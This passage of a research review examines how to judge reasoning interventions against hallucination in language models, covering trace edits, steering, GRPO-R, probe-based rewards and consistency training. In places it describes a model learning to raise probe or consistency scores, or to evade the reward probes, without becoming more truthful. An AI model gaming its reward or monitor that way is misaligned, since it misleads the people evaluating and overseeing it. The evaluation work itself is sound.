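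The effect of an edit also depends on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took traces that led to correct answers, altered one step, removed everything after it and let the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the final answer became wrong in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. On school maths, the model usually reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

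Jia and Mu attribute almost all of this variation to difficulty, but the type of edit seems to matter too. On the multistep arithmetic problems in the hard set, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Verbal edits, such as asserting a wrong conclusion, did so less than a quarter of the time.

An edit can change how much the model relies on the edited step. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, altered digits in gpt-oss-20b's traces for three-digit additions. When they changed the total in "So the sum is 546", the model copied the altered total only about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

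For one of the intermediate sums, the model's next number followed the altered digit in 21.1% of cases. When Kang and colleagues forced the model to use attention patterns recorded from unaltered traces, the figure rose to 73.3%. With patterns from other altered traces, it was 14.7%. The model evidently shifts its attention away from a step that looks wrong, so it may have been using a step before the edit even if the edit has no effect. But addition makes this recovery easy, because the model can often work out the sum without the written steps.

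### Designing a fair comparison

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 58 sources for evidence that an intervention can improve a model's reasoning while making it less factually reliable. None of the sources established this under matched conditions.

A fair comparison uses the same questions, source documents, decoding settings and labelling rules in both conditions. The labels must be independent of the detector, and ideally the grader shouldn't know which condition an answer comes from. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes labelling errors that are correlated with the detector's scores from those that are not.

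In the AUROC example, suppose the grader wrongly accepts 10 of the 20 false answers that the detector misses. The measured AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.83, although the detector is no better. If the 10 mistakes are instead split evenly between suspicious and ordinary-looking false answers, the measured AUROC falls to 0.71. Labels can also favour one condition over another. The ROUGE-L labels described earlier penalise long answers, so an intervention that only shortens answers could seem to reduce hallucinations.

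The intervention and its baseline must also use equal computation, because a model that generates more text gets more chances to detect a mistake. In the study by von Recum and colleagues, inserting an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph lengthened all nine models' traces by more than 50%, not counting the paragraph itself. Rephrasing the trace shortened it by 22% to 62% for seven of the models. A fair baseline could use the same number of tokens for a majority vote. For methods that choose among candidate steps, the token count must include rejected candidates.

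A harmless edit shows how much of the effect comes from interrupting the model at all. It should resemble the intervention as closely as possible without the part that is supposed to help:

| Intervention | Possible control |
|---|---|
| Rewriting or inserting a step | A paraphrase, or a correct step that adds nothing new |
| Prompting mid-trace | A neutral phrase of the same length |
| Retrieving evidence | An unrelated passage of the same length |
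| Steering hidden states | A random direction with the same strength |
| Choosing among sampled steps | A random choice from the same candidates |

Edits that seem harmless can still reduce accuracy. Of the seven edits that von Recum and colleagues tested, which included false facts and random characters, paraphrasing did so most consistently. They think this is because it removed expressions of doubt that help a model correct itself. Adding a correct step from another model was closer to neutral, at least for length, which changed by less than 10% for seven of the nine models. Using more than one control would make such side effects easier to spot.

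Abstentions need a separate count, because a model can give fewer false answers simply by answering fewer questions. Huang separates coverage C, the share of questions answered, from the error rate among those answers:

false answers per question = C × error rate among answered questions

A test must measure both how often the model answers and how often its answers are wrong, as results that Huang cites for DoLa show. DoLa is a decoding method that compares the predictions of different layers. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-33B, it raised the share of informative answers from 69.0% to 92.4%, and the share both informative and true from 31.7% to 49.1%. If uninformative replies count as abstentions, the error rate among answered questions fell from 54% to 47%. But the model also answered far more questions, so false answers rose from 37.3% to 43.3% of all questions.

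An intervention may reduce false answers by making the model answer fewer questions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) recommends plotting usefulness against error across all thresholds and comparing the method's usefulness with the baseline's at the same error rate. It also recommends checking whether the model becomes less helpful on other tasks, since a model made more cautious about facts may decline requests it could have handled.

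## How well does each family judge a reasoning intervention?

Neither family can show by itself that a reasoning intervention made answers more truthful. Inference-based scores show which steps changed, but the intervention may change the scores directly, without making the answers more truthful. Self-consistency scores show whether answers became more stable, but a stable answer can still be false. Researchers therefore tend to rely on answer keys, human reviewers or a separate grading model.

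### Scoring the trace step by step

The main advantage of inference-based detection is that it can score every step of the trace the model actually wrote. Suppose a trace has eight steps and an intervention rewrites the fifth. The first four steps are the same in both versions and keep the same scores, so any difference comes from step five or later. The streaming probes of Lu and colleagues, which score each sentence as the model writes it, would suit this comparison. Self-consistency methods draw fresh samples, which are harder to compare step by step because each one may solve the problem by a different route. This problem also affects RACE, which compares traces as well as answers.

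However, the score of a rewritten step is hard to interpret if an editor wrote the step. Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to write some text, and editors usually insert text that the model didn't write. In the bike trip problem, the model ignores the second stop and answers 40. Suppose it gives each token in its faulty step a probability of 0.9, for a perplexity of 1.11. An editor then replaces the step with the correct statement that the second stop is at mile 45, and the model gives each token in the new step a probability of 0.4. The perplexity rises to 2.5, so the correct step looks more suspicious than the faulty one.

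Trained probes may have less of this problem, since Obeso and colleagues' probes worked almost as well on text written by a different model. But that test used whole answers, and a correction in the middle of someone else's argument may be harder to judge.

Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring only what the model writes after the edit and checking the inserted text separately. They can also insert a paraphrase of the original faulty step. If the paraphrase raises perplexity as much as the correction does, the rise reflects who wrote the step rather than whether it is true.

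### Steering towards a better score

Steering creates a more serious problem, because the detector may read the same hidden states that the intervention changes. *U-Space* (2026) introduces a way to read a model's uncertainty from its hidden states, and steering along the same directions can make the model more uncertain. Suppose a detector scores a hidden state h by its product with a direction v, and an intervention adds αv to the state:

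v · (h + αv) = v · h + α‖v‖²

If v has length 1 and α is 2, the score of every steered state rises by 2, whether the answer is true or false. The order of the answers stays the same, so AUROC measured at that point doesn't change, but a threshold set before the intervention no longer works.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, use a detection score as the target of the steering. Their method, USteer, relies on the fact that a language model stores a vector w for every token in its vocabulary. The most likely next token is the one whose vector has the largest product with the final hidden state z. With w as the vector of that token, the confidence score is

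g(z) = (w · z)² / ‖z‖²

The score is high when the hidden state points in nearly the same direction as w. If w has length 1, an angle of 60 degrees gives a score of 0.25 and an angle of 45 degrees gives 0.5. USteer computes this score at several late layers for every token. At each of these layers, it finds the direction in which the score rises fastest and moves the layer's hidden state x a distance α that way:

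x ← x + α · ∇g / ‖∇g‖

This steering pushes the model towards whichever token it already favours at that layer. In the bike trip problem, it would strengthen "40" as readily as "25". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that steering may reinforce an error the model is already confident in.

Liu and colleagues evaluated USteer by comparing extracted final answers with answer keys on four sets of commonsense and maths questions, without using a hallucination detector. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and by 0.4 to 2.2 points with Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. With Qwen-3-32B, the gains were between zero and 0.5 points, and the gain on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, was one extra correct answer out of 229.

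The 95% confidence intervals for the two smaller models are about ±6 points on the two small question sets and ±2 to ±3 points on the larger ones, so Liu and colleagues don't claim that these gains are statistically significant. Repeated sampling gives stronger evidence. On CommonsenseQA at a temperature of 1, the Llama model's average accuracy over five runs rose from 45.4% to 48.8%, with intervals of less than ±0.4 points. Those intervals account for random variation between runs but not for the choice of questions.

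It is also unclear whether the gains come from the score's ability to detect errors. With the Llama model on StrategyQA, the score had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.52 in the last three layers, barely better than guessing. Yet steering raised accuracy most there. Liu and colleagues didn't compare this with steering in a random direction at the same strength, which would show how much any disturbance helps.

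Both families of detectors would have shown an improvement. At a temperature of 1, steering raised the average probability of the sampled tokens from 0.675 to 0.719 and reduced the average number of distinct answers in five runs from 2.37 to 2.20. Neither figure distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Switching to a self-consistency detector is not enough to avoid the effects of steering, because a more confident model also gives more similar samples.

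### One score for detection and training

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, use one signal both to detect false reasoning and to train a model to avoid it. Their Reasoning Score measures how much the model's prediction of the next token changes across its late layers. It converts the hidden states at several late layers into token probabilities, as if each were the last layer. It then compares these with the model's final probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

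JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

H is entropy and M is the average of the distributions P and Q. Identical distributions have a divergence of 0. If a late layer gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the last layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.10. The Reasoning Score of a step is the average divergence over its tokens and the chosen layers.

Sun and colleagues interpret a low score as shallow pattern-matching, a higher one as deeper reasoning, and an extremely high one as overthinking. To test this, they added irrelevant remarks to school maths problems. Steps that GPT-4o labelled as misled by a remark scored lower than the other steps.

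The detector combines the average Reasoning Score with three other measures: how much the score fluctuates early in the trace, how strongly later steps attend to earlier steps with unusual scores, and how closely the score tracks perplexity. In tests with two reasoning models, its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.80 across maths, science and multi-step factual questions.

For training, Sun and colleagues started from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. It samples several outputs for each question and reinforces those that earn more reward than the rest. Their version, GRPO-R, adds the Reasoning Score R to the reward for each step k:

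reward for step k = R_k − R_(k+1), plus the reward for the final answer at the last step

No step follows the last one, so nothing is subtracted from its score. Each step's credit is the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. Suppose three steps have scores of 1, 3 and 2, and the final answer earns 1. The rewards are −2, 1 and 3, so the credits before rescaling are 2, 4 and 3. Each of these credits equals the step's own score plus the reward for the answer.

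The training therefore directly rewards higher Reasoning Scores. A higher score after training would show that the model had responded to the reward, but not that its reasoning contained fewer false statements. Sun and colleagues try to prevent overthinking by limiting the score, but they describe the limit in two ways. In one, a step above the limit gets no bonus. In the other, it keeps the maximum bonus, which would still reward overthinking.

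The detector's results also give little support for rewarding a high Reasoning Score. When the detector classified single traces from the 7-billion-parameter model, the best weight for the average Reasoning Score was zero in all three subjects, so the detector relied on its other measures.

As an independent check, Sun and colleagues compared the accuracy of final answers after training with GRPO-R and with plain GRPO on the same 2,000 maths problems. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, accuracy on MATH-500 was 78.8% for GRPO-R and 77.0% for plain GRPO. On two subsets of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GRPO-R scored 41.4% and 35.7%, while plain GRPO scored 35.9% on both. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, every GPQA score was between 20% and 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

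These results suggest a modest improvement in answers, but they don't show that the reasoning steps became more truthful. The detector's performance may also depend heavily on the data. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, tested it with two other reasoning models on four question sets and got AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62.

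### Training against probes

A probe can also serve as a reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Goodfire trained the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT this way and report 58% fewer hallucinations. The model wrote long factual answers rather than reasoning traces, but the method inserted corrections into its text and had it continue from there, much as an editor might insert a reasoning step.

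Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, first labelled the factual claims in Gemma's answers. Prasad and colleagues used these labels to train one probe that locates claims and another that predicts which are false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores become part of the reward. Computing these rewards cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps. Using Gemini instead would have cost an estimated $344,000.

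The model may learn to score well on the probes without becoming more truthful. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could therefore change the scores only by writing different text, not by rearranging its hidden states. It could still learn to write false text that scored well on the frozen copy.

According to Goodfire's summary, *Features as Rewards*, Gemini rather than the probes judged the final result, on 999 held-out prompts. This check is only partly independent, because Gemini also labelled the probes' data, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini consistently accepts some kind of false claim, the probes learn to accept it too, and the evaluation can't reveal the mistake.

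Suppose Gemini detects 80 of 100 false claims before training, then detects 34 and misses 40 after training. The measured number of false claims would fall by 58%, but the true number would fall by only 26%, from 100 to 74. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand, which makes such a large discrepancy unlikely, though a different grader would give a stronger check.

Training the model accounts for only part of the 58% reduction. By itself, the trained model made 10% fewer false claims. Inserting corrections and retractions made the text after them more accurate, which added 35 percentage points. The remaining 13 points came from the claims that these insertions resolved. Goodfire reports that later errors fell 24.9% when the untrained model inserted its own corrections. The 58% reduction also requires generating 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and using the probes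 to select among them.

Other tests make some trivial explanations for the drop in errors less likely. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't reduce errors by making fewer claims. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. Scores on standard benchmarks changed little, although accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

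The probes would have been a poor substitute for the final evaluation. The probe that flags false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. On the trained model's answers, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, but it caught only 56% of false claims. The drop is partly because the probe had the harder task of working with claims located by another probe instead of by Gemini.

Training did not appear to make the reward probes useless. They chose equally good corrections whether they read the frozen model's hidden states or the trained model's. This comparison used one random seed, and Prasad and colleagues say longer training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

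### Where to start the new samples

For self-consistency detection, researchers have to decide where each new sample begins. If it begins at the question, the model writes a new trace each time and the intervention acts on it, so the samples can reveal unreliability in either the trace or the intervention. If it begins at the edited step, everything up to that point stays fixed and the samples test only what follows.

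Suppose a model makes a false first step in 3 of 10 traces, and its answer always follows from that step. Ten samples from the question give seven right answers and three identical wrong ones, with a semantic entropy of 0.61. Ten continuations of one bad trace all give the wrong answer, with a semantic entropy of 0. Agreement among these continuations can't reveal the error because they all share the false first step.

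Continuations are more useful for finding out what a particular step does. Sun and colleagues used them to label their test data by looking for a step after which more than 90% of 16 continuations (at least 15) ended in a wrong answer. The model rarely recovers after such a step. This method works because they compared the continuations with known answers, not just with each other.

Some edits are difficult to test on new traces generated from the question. A handwritten correction fits only one trace, so repeating it requires a general rule, such as correcting the first false statement. An editor then has to apply that rule to each new trace, and the result depends partly on how well the editor finds errors.

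The point in a trace where continuations start can also affect how much they agree. Scalena and colleagues found that models often settle on an answer long before a trace ends, so continuations that start late will tend to agree. *Token-level uncertainty and hidden state dynamics in language models* (2025) cites earlier work showing that individual tokens are important to a model's certainty. Moving the starting point past one such token could change the measured agreement considerably.

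Zhang and colleagues studied a related question with their method, answer-agreement representation shaping (ARS). Instead of drawing ordinary samples, they added random noise to the hidden state at the last token of the reasoning trace and let the model write its answer from there. The stability of an answer is

stability = P(answer after noise agrees with the original answer)

If five of six noisy runs give the original answer, the estimated stability is 0.83. ARS uses such runs to train a small linear map that moves the hidden states of agreeing answers closer together and those of disagreeing answers further apart. A detector can then score the mapped state of a single generation. Like a semantic entropy probe, ARS is inference-based when used but is trained on agreement between runs.

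On TruthfulQA with Qwen3-8B, detection worked best when noise was added at the end of the reasoning trace. Earlier noise disrupted the rest of the reasoning and left fewer answers that agreed with the original. Noise in the middle of the answer produced less variety, because the words already written constrained the rest. A study that compares agreement before and after an intervention therefore needs to disturb or restart the model at an equivalent point both times.

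The kind of disturbance also matters, and stability under one kind is evidently not interchangeable with stability under another. In the same setting, a trained probe had an AUROC of 0.79 without ARS and 0.84 with it. When Zhang and colleagues trained the map by changing the text of the trace instead of adding noise, the AUROC was 0.73 with deleted tokens, 0.79 with masked tokens and 0.49 with paraphrases.

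Zhang and colleagues classified 80.7% of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers correctly using stability alone. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were right. If 80% were right, a detector that accepted every answer would do almost as well.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

An intervention can improve agreement while making accuracy worse. Suppose six of ten samples give the same wrong answer and four give the right one, so semantic entropy is 0.67 nats. If an intervention makes all ten give that wrong answer, semantic entropy falls to zero, its best possible value, while accuracy falls from 40% to zero.

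| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 6 | 40% | 0.67 |
| After a harmful intervention | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| After a successful intervention | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The detector can't distinguish the harmful intervention from the successful one. SelfCheckGPT has the same weakness. If it scores the wrong answer by the share of samples that contradict that answer, the score falls from 0.4 to 0.

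Semantic entropy can also make a real improvement look like a setback. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question and gives the right one 20% of the time, so its semantic entropy is 0.50. An intervention that raises this share to 50% also raises the entropy to 0.69, the maximum for two answers. Entropy starts to fall only when the right answer becomes the more common one.

*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* found cases in which false reasoning traces had lower semantic entropy than correct ones. The paper attributes this to models that keep returning to the same false claim, which makes the traces less varied. Asking a model to check its work could have the same effect if the model repeats the false claim each time it checks.

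### Training for agreement

Agreement is an especially poor test when the intervention itself rewards agreement. Hu, Hu and colleagues published such a method in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (July 2026). They argue that many false steps concern facts that the model can state correctly elsewhere but gets wrong in the context of a longer argument. Other attempts at the same question may therefore contain the correct fact and expose the mistake.

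Their method, SSC-GRPO, generates eight attempts at each question. The model in training judges whether each of the other attempts supports a given step (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). The step's consistency score is

consistency = Σ_j α_j · verdict_j

The weight α_j is 0.8 if attempt j reached the right answer and 0.2 if it didn't. Training then gives more credit to steps with higher scores.

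Suppose one attempt is right and seven are wrong because they all contain the same false statement. In each wrong attempt, the six other wrong attempts support the statement and the right one contradicts it, so it scores 6 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. All seven wrong attempts contradict the true statement in the right attempt, so it scores −1.4. The false statement looks more consistent even though the right attempt has more weight.

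The reward for the final answer limits the damage. The consistency score can change the strength of a step's training signal by at most 20%, so training still reinforces the right attempt and discourages the wrong ones. If all eight attempts are wrong and earn the same reward, GRPO has no difference to learn from.

Hu and colleagues found that the proportion of consistent steps rose during training and interpreted this as a reduction in hallucinations. The argument is circular because the method rewards consistency, so it should increase consistency even if the steps are no more truthful. The model being trained also judges consistency, so the proportion could rise because the model became more lenient.

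With GPT-4.1 as the reference for judgement quality, Qwen3-4B-Instruct agreed with it on 84.6% of 553 pairs, and Qwen3-4B-Base on 74.8% of 210 pairs. This is some evidence that the reward is meaningful at the start of training. Repeating the check with the trained models would show whether training had changed how they judge.

Accuracy on separate question sets is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's own verdicts. On three sets that test for hallucinations, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 47.4% after plain GRPO and 48.6% after SSC-GRPO, a small gain.

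Hu and colleagues also had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, classify errors before and after training. Correct answers rose from 66.3% to 72.2%. The share of answers that misstated a fact the model got right when asked separately fell from 22.8% to 16.9%. These figures compare SSC-GRPO only with the untrained model, so they don't show how much of the improvement plain GRPO would have achieved.

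### Correcting a flawed trace

Correcting a false step in a model's reasoning often fails to correct its answer. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations* tested this on questions about internet technical standards known as RFCs. In one case, when asked which document RFC 3866 had replaced, a model invented a title for RFC 3866 and wrongly concluded that it had replaced none.

The experiment used 40 traces with hallucinations and 30 without. A language model located the first false statement in each flawed trace, and humans checked its work. The researchers then inserted a correction before, at or after that point, worded like the model's own thinking. They deleted the rest of the trace and let DeepSeek-R1-14B continue. Two experts reviewed every result, and a third settled disagreements.

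The model accepted 71.8% of the edits, but only 22.5% of the corrections reversed the false outcome. Earlier edits had more influence than later ones. The model sometimes rejected a correction and introduced new errors, and sometimes dropped one false claim in response to a correction but kept another.

A detector that scored only the steps could therefore greatly overstate the success of these edits. The 22.5% may also be too high, since some of these answers might have changed even without a correction.

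The same paper tested seven detectors on unedited traces, so it doesn't show how well they would judge the corrections. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 and SelfCheckGPT 0.71. The other five, including token entropy and an attention score, had AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.53. The paper's introduction reports that every alternative to the best method was below 0.55, which contradicts its result for SelfCheckGPT.

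These results favour self-consistency, but the choice of test questions may have affected them. The researchers used agreement across several generations, along with the reference documents, to identify and select hallucinations, so the labels are not fully independent of the signal that semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT measure. Semantic entropy was also slow, taking up to two hours for an input of about 1,000 tokens.

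### Matching the detector to the intervention

It is sensible to judge an intervention by a signal that it doesn't directly change or reward, and then check that signal against labelled answers. If a method selects steps for low perplexity, agreement between full samples is more informative than perplexity. If a method selects for agreement, a probe is the better choice. Steering is harder to judge because it can affect both signals, as USteer did.

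None of the experiments above compared the two families as judges of the same intervention, so the table's recommended families and checks are based on argument. The last column shows whether the main fault also has experimental support.

| Intervention | More suitable family | Main fault | Check that exposes it | Basis for the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting or inserting a step | Inference-based, applied to the text after the edit | The steps may look better while the answer stays false | Label the final answers separately | Experiment: the model accepted most edits in the RFC study, but few reversed the outcome |
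| Prompting mid-trace | Self-consistency, starting from the question | The prompt may make the model repeat one wrong answer | Use a neutral prompt and compare the answers with a key | Argument |
| Retrieving evidence | Self-consistency, with a new search for each sample | A misleading passage can make all the samples agree | Include misleading passages with known answers | Experiment: semantic entropy did no better than guessing on the contradictory passages of Hajji and colleagues |
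| Steering hidden states | Self-consistency, starting from the question | Steering can increase both confidence and agreement | Steer in a random direction at the same strength and label the answers | Experiment: both signals moved in the tests by Liu and colleagues |
| Choosing steps by perplexity | Self-consistency, starting from the question | Perplexity falls because the method selects for it | Choose randomly from the same candidates and label the answers | Argument |
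| Choosing or rewarding steps by agreement | Inference-based, using a probe trained on correctness | Agreement rises even if the shared answer is false | Compare with plain training on labelled questions | Experiment for the rise in agreement, from Hu and colleagues; argument for the false answers |
| Training against a probe or the Reasoning Score | Self-consistency, starting from the question | The model may learn to raise the score without becoming more truthful | Use a grader that did not label the training data | Argument; Prasad and colleagues found no sign of it in their experiment |
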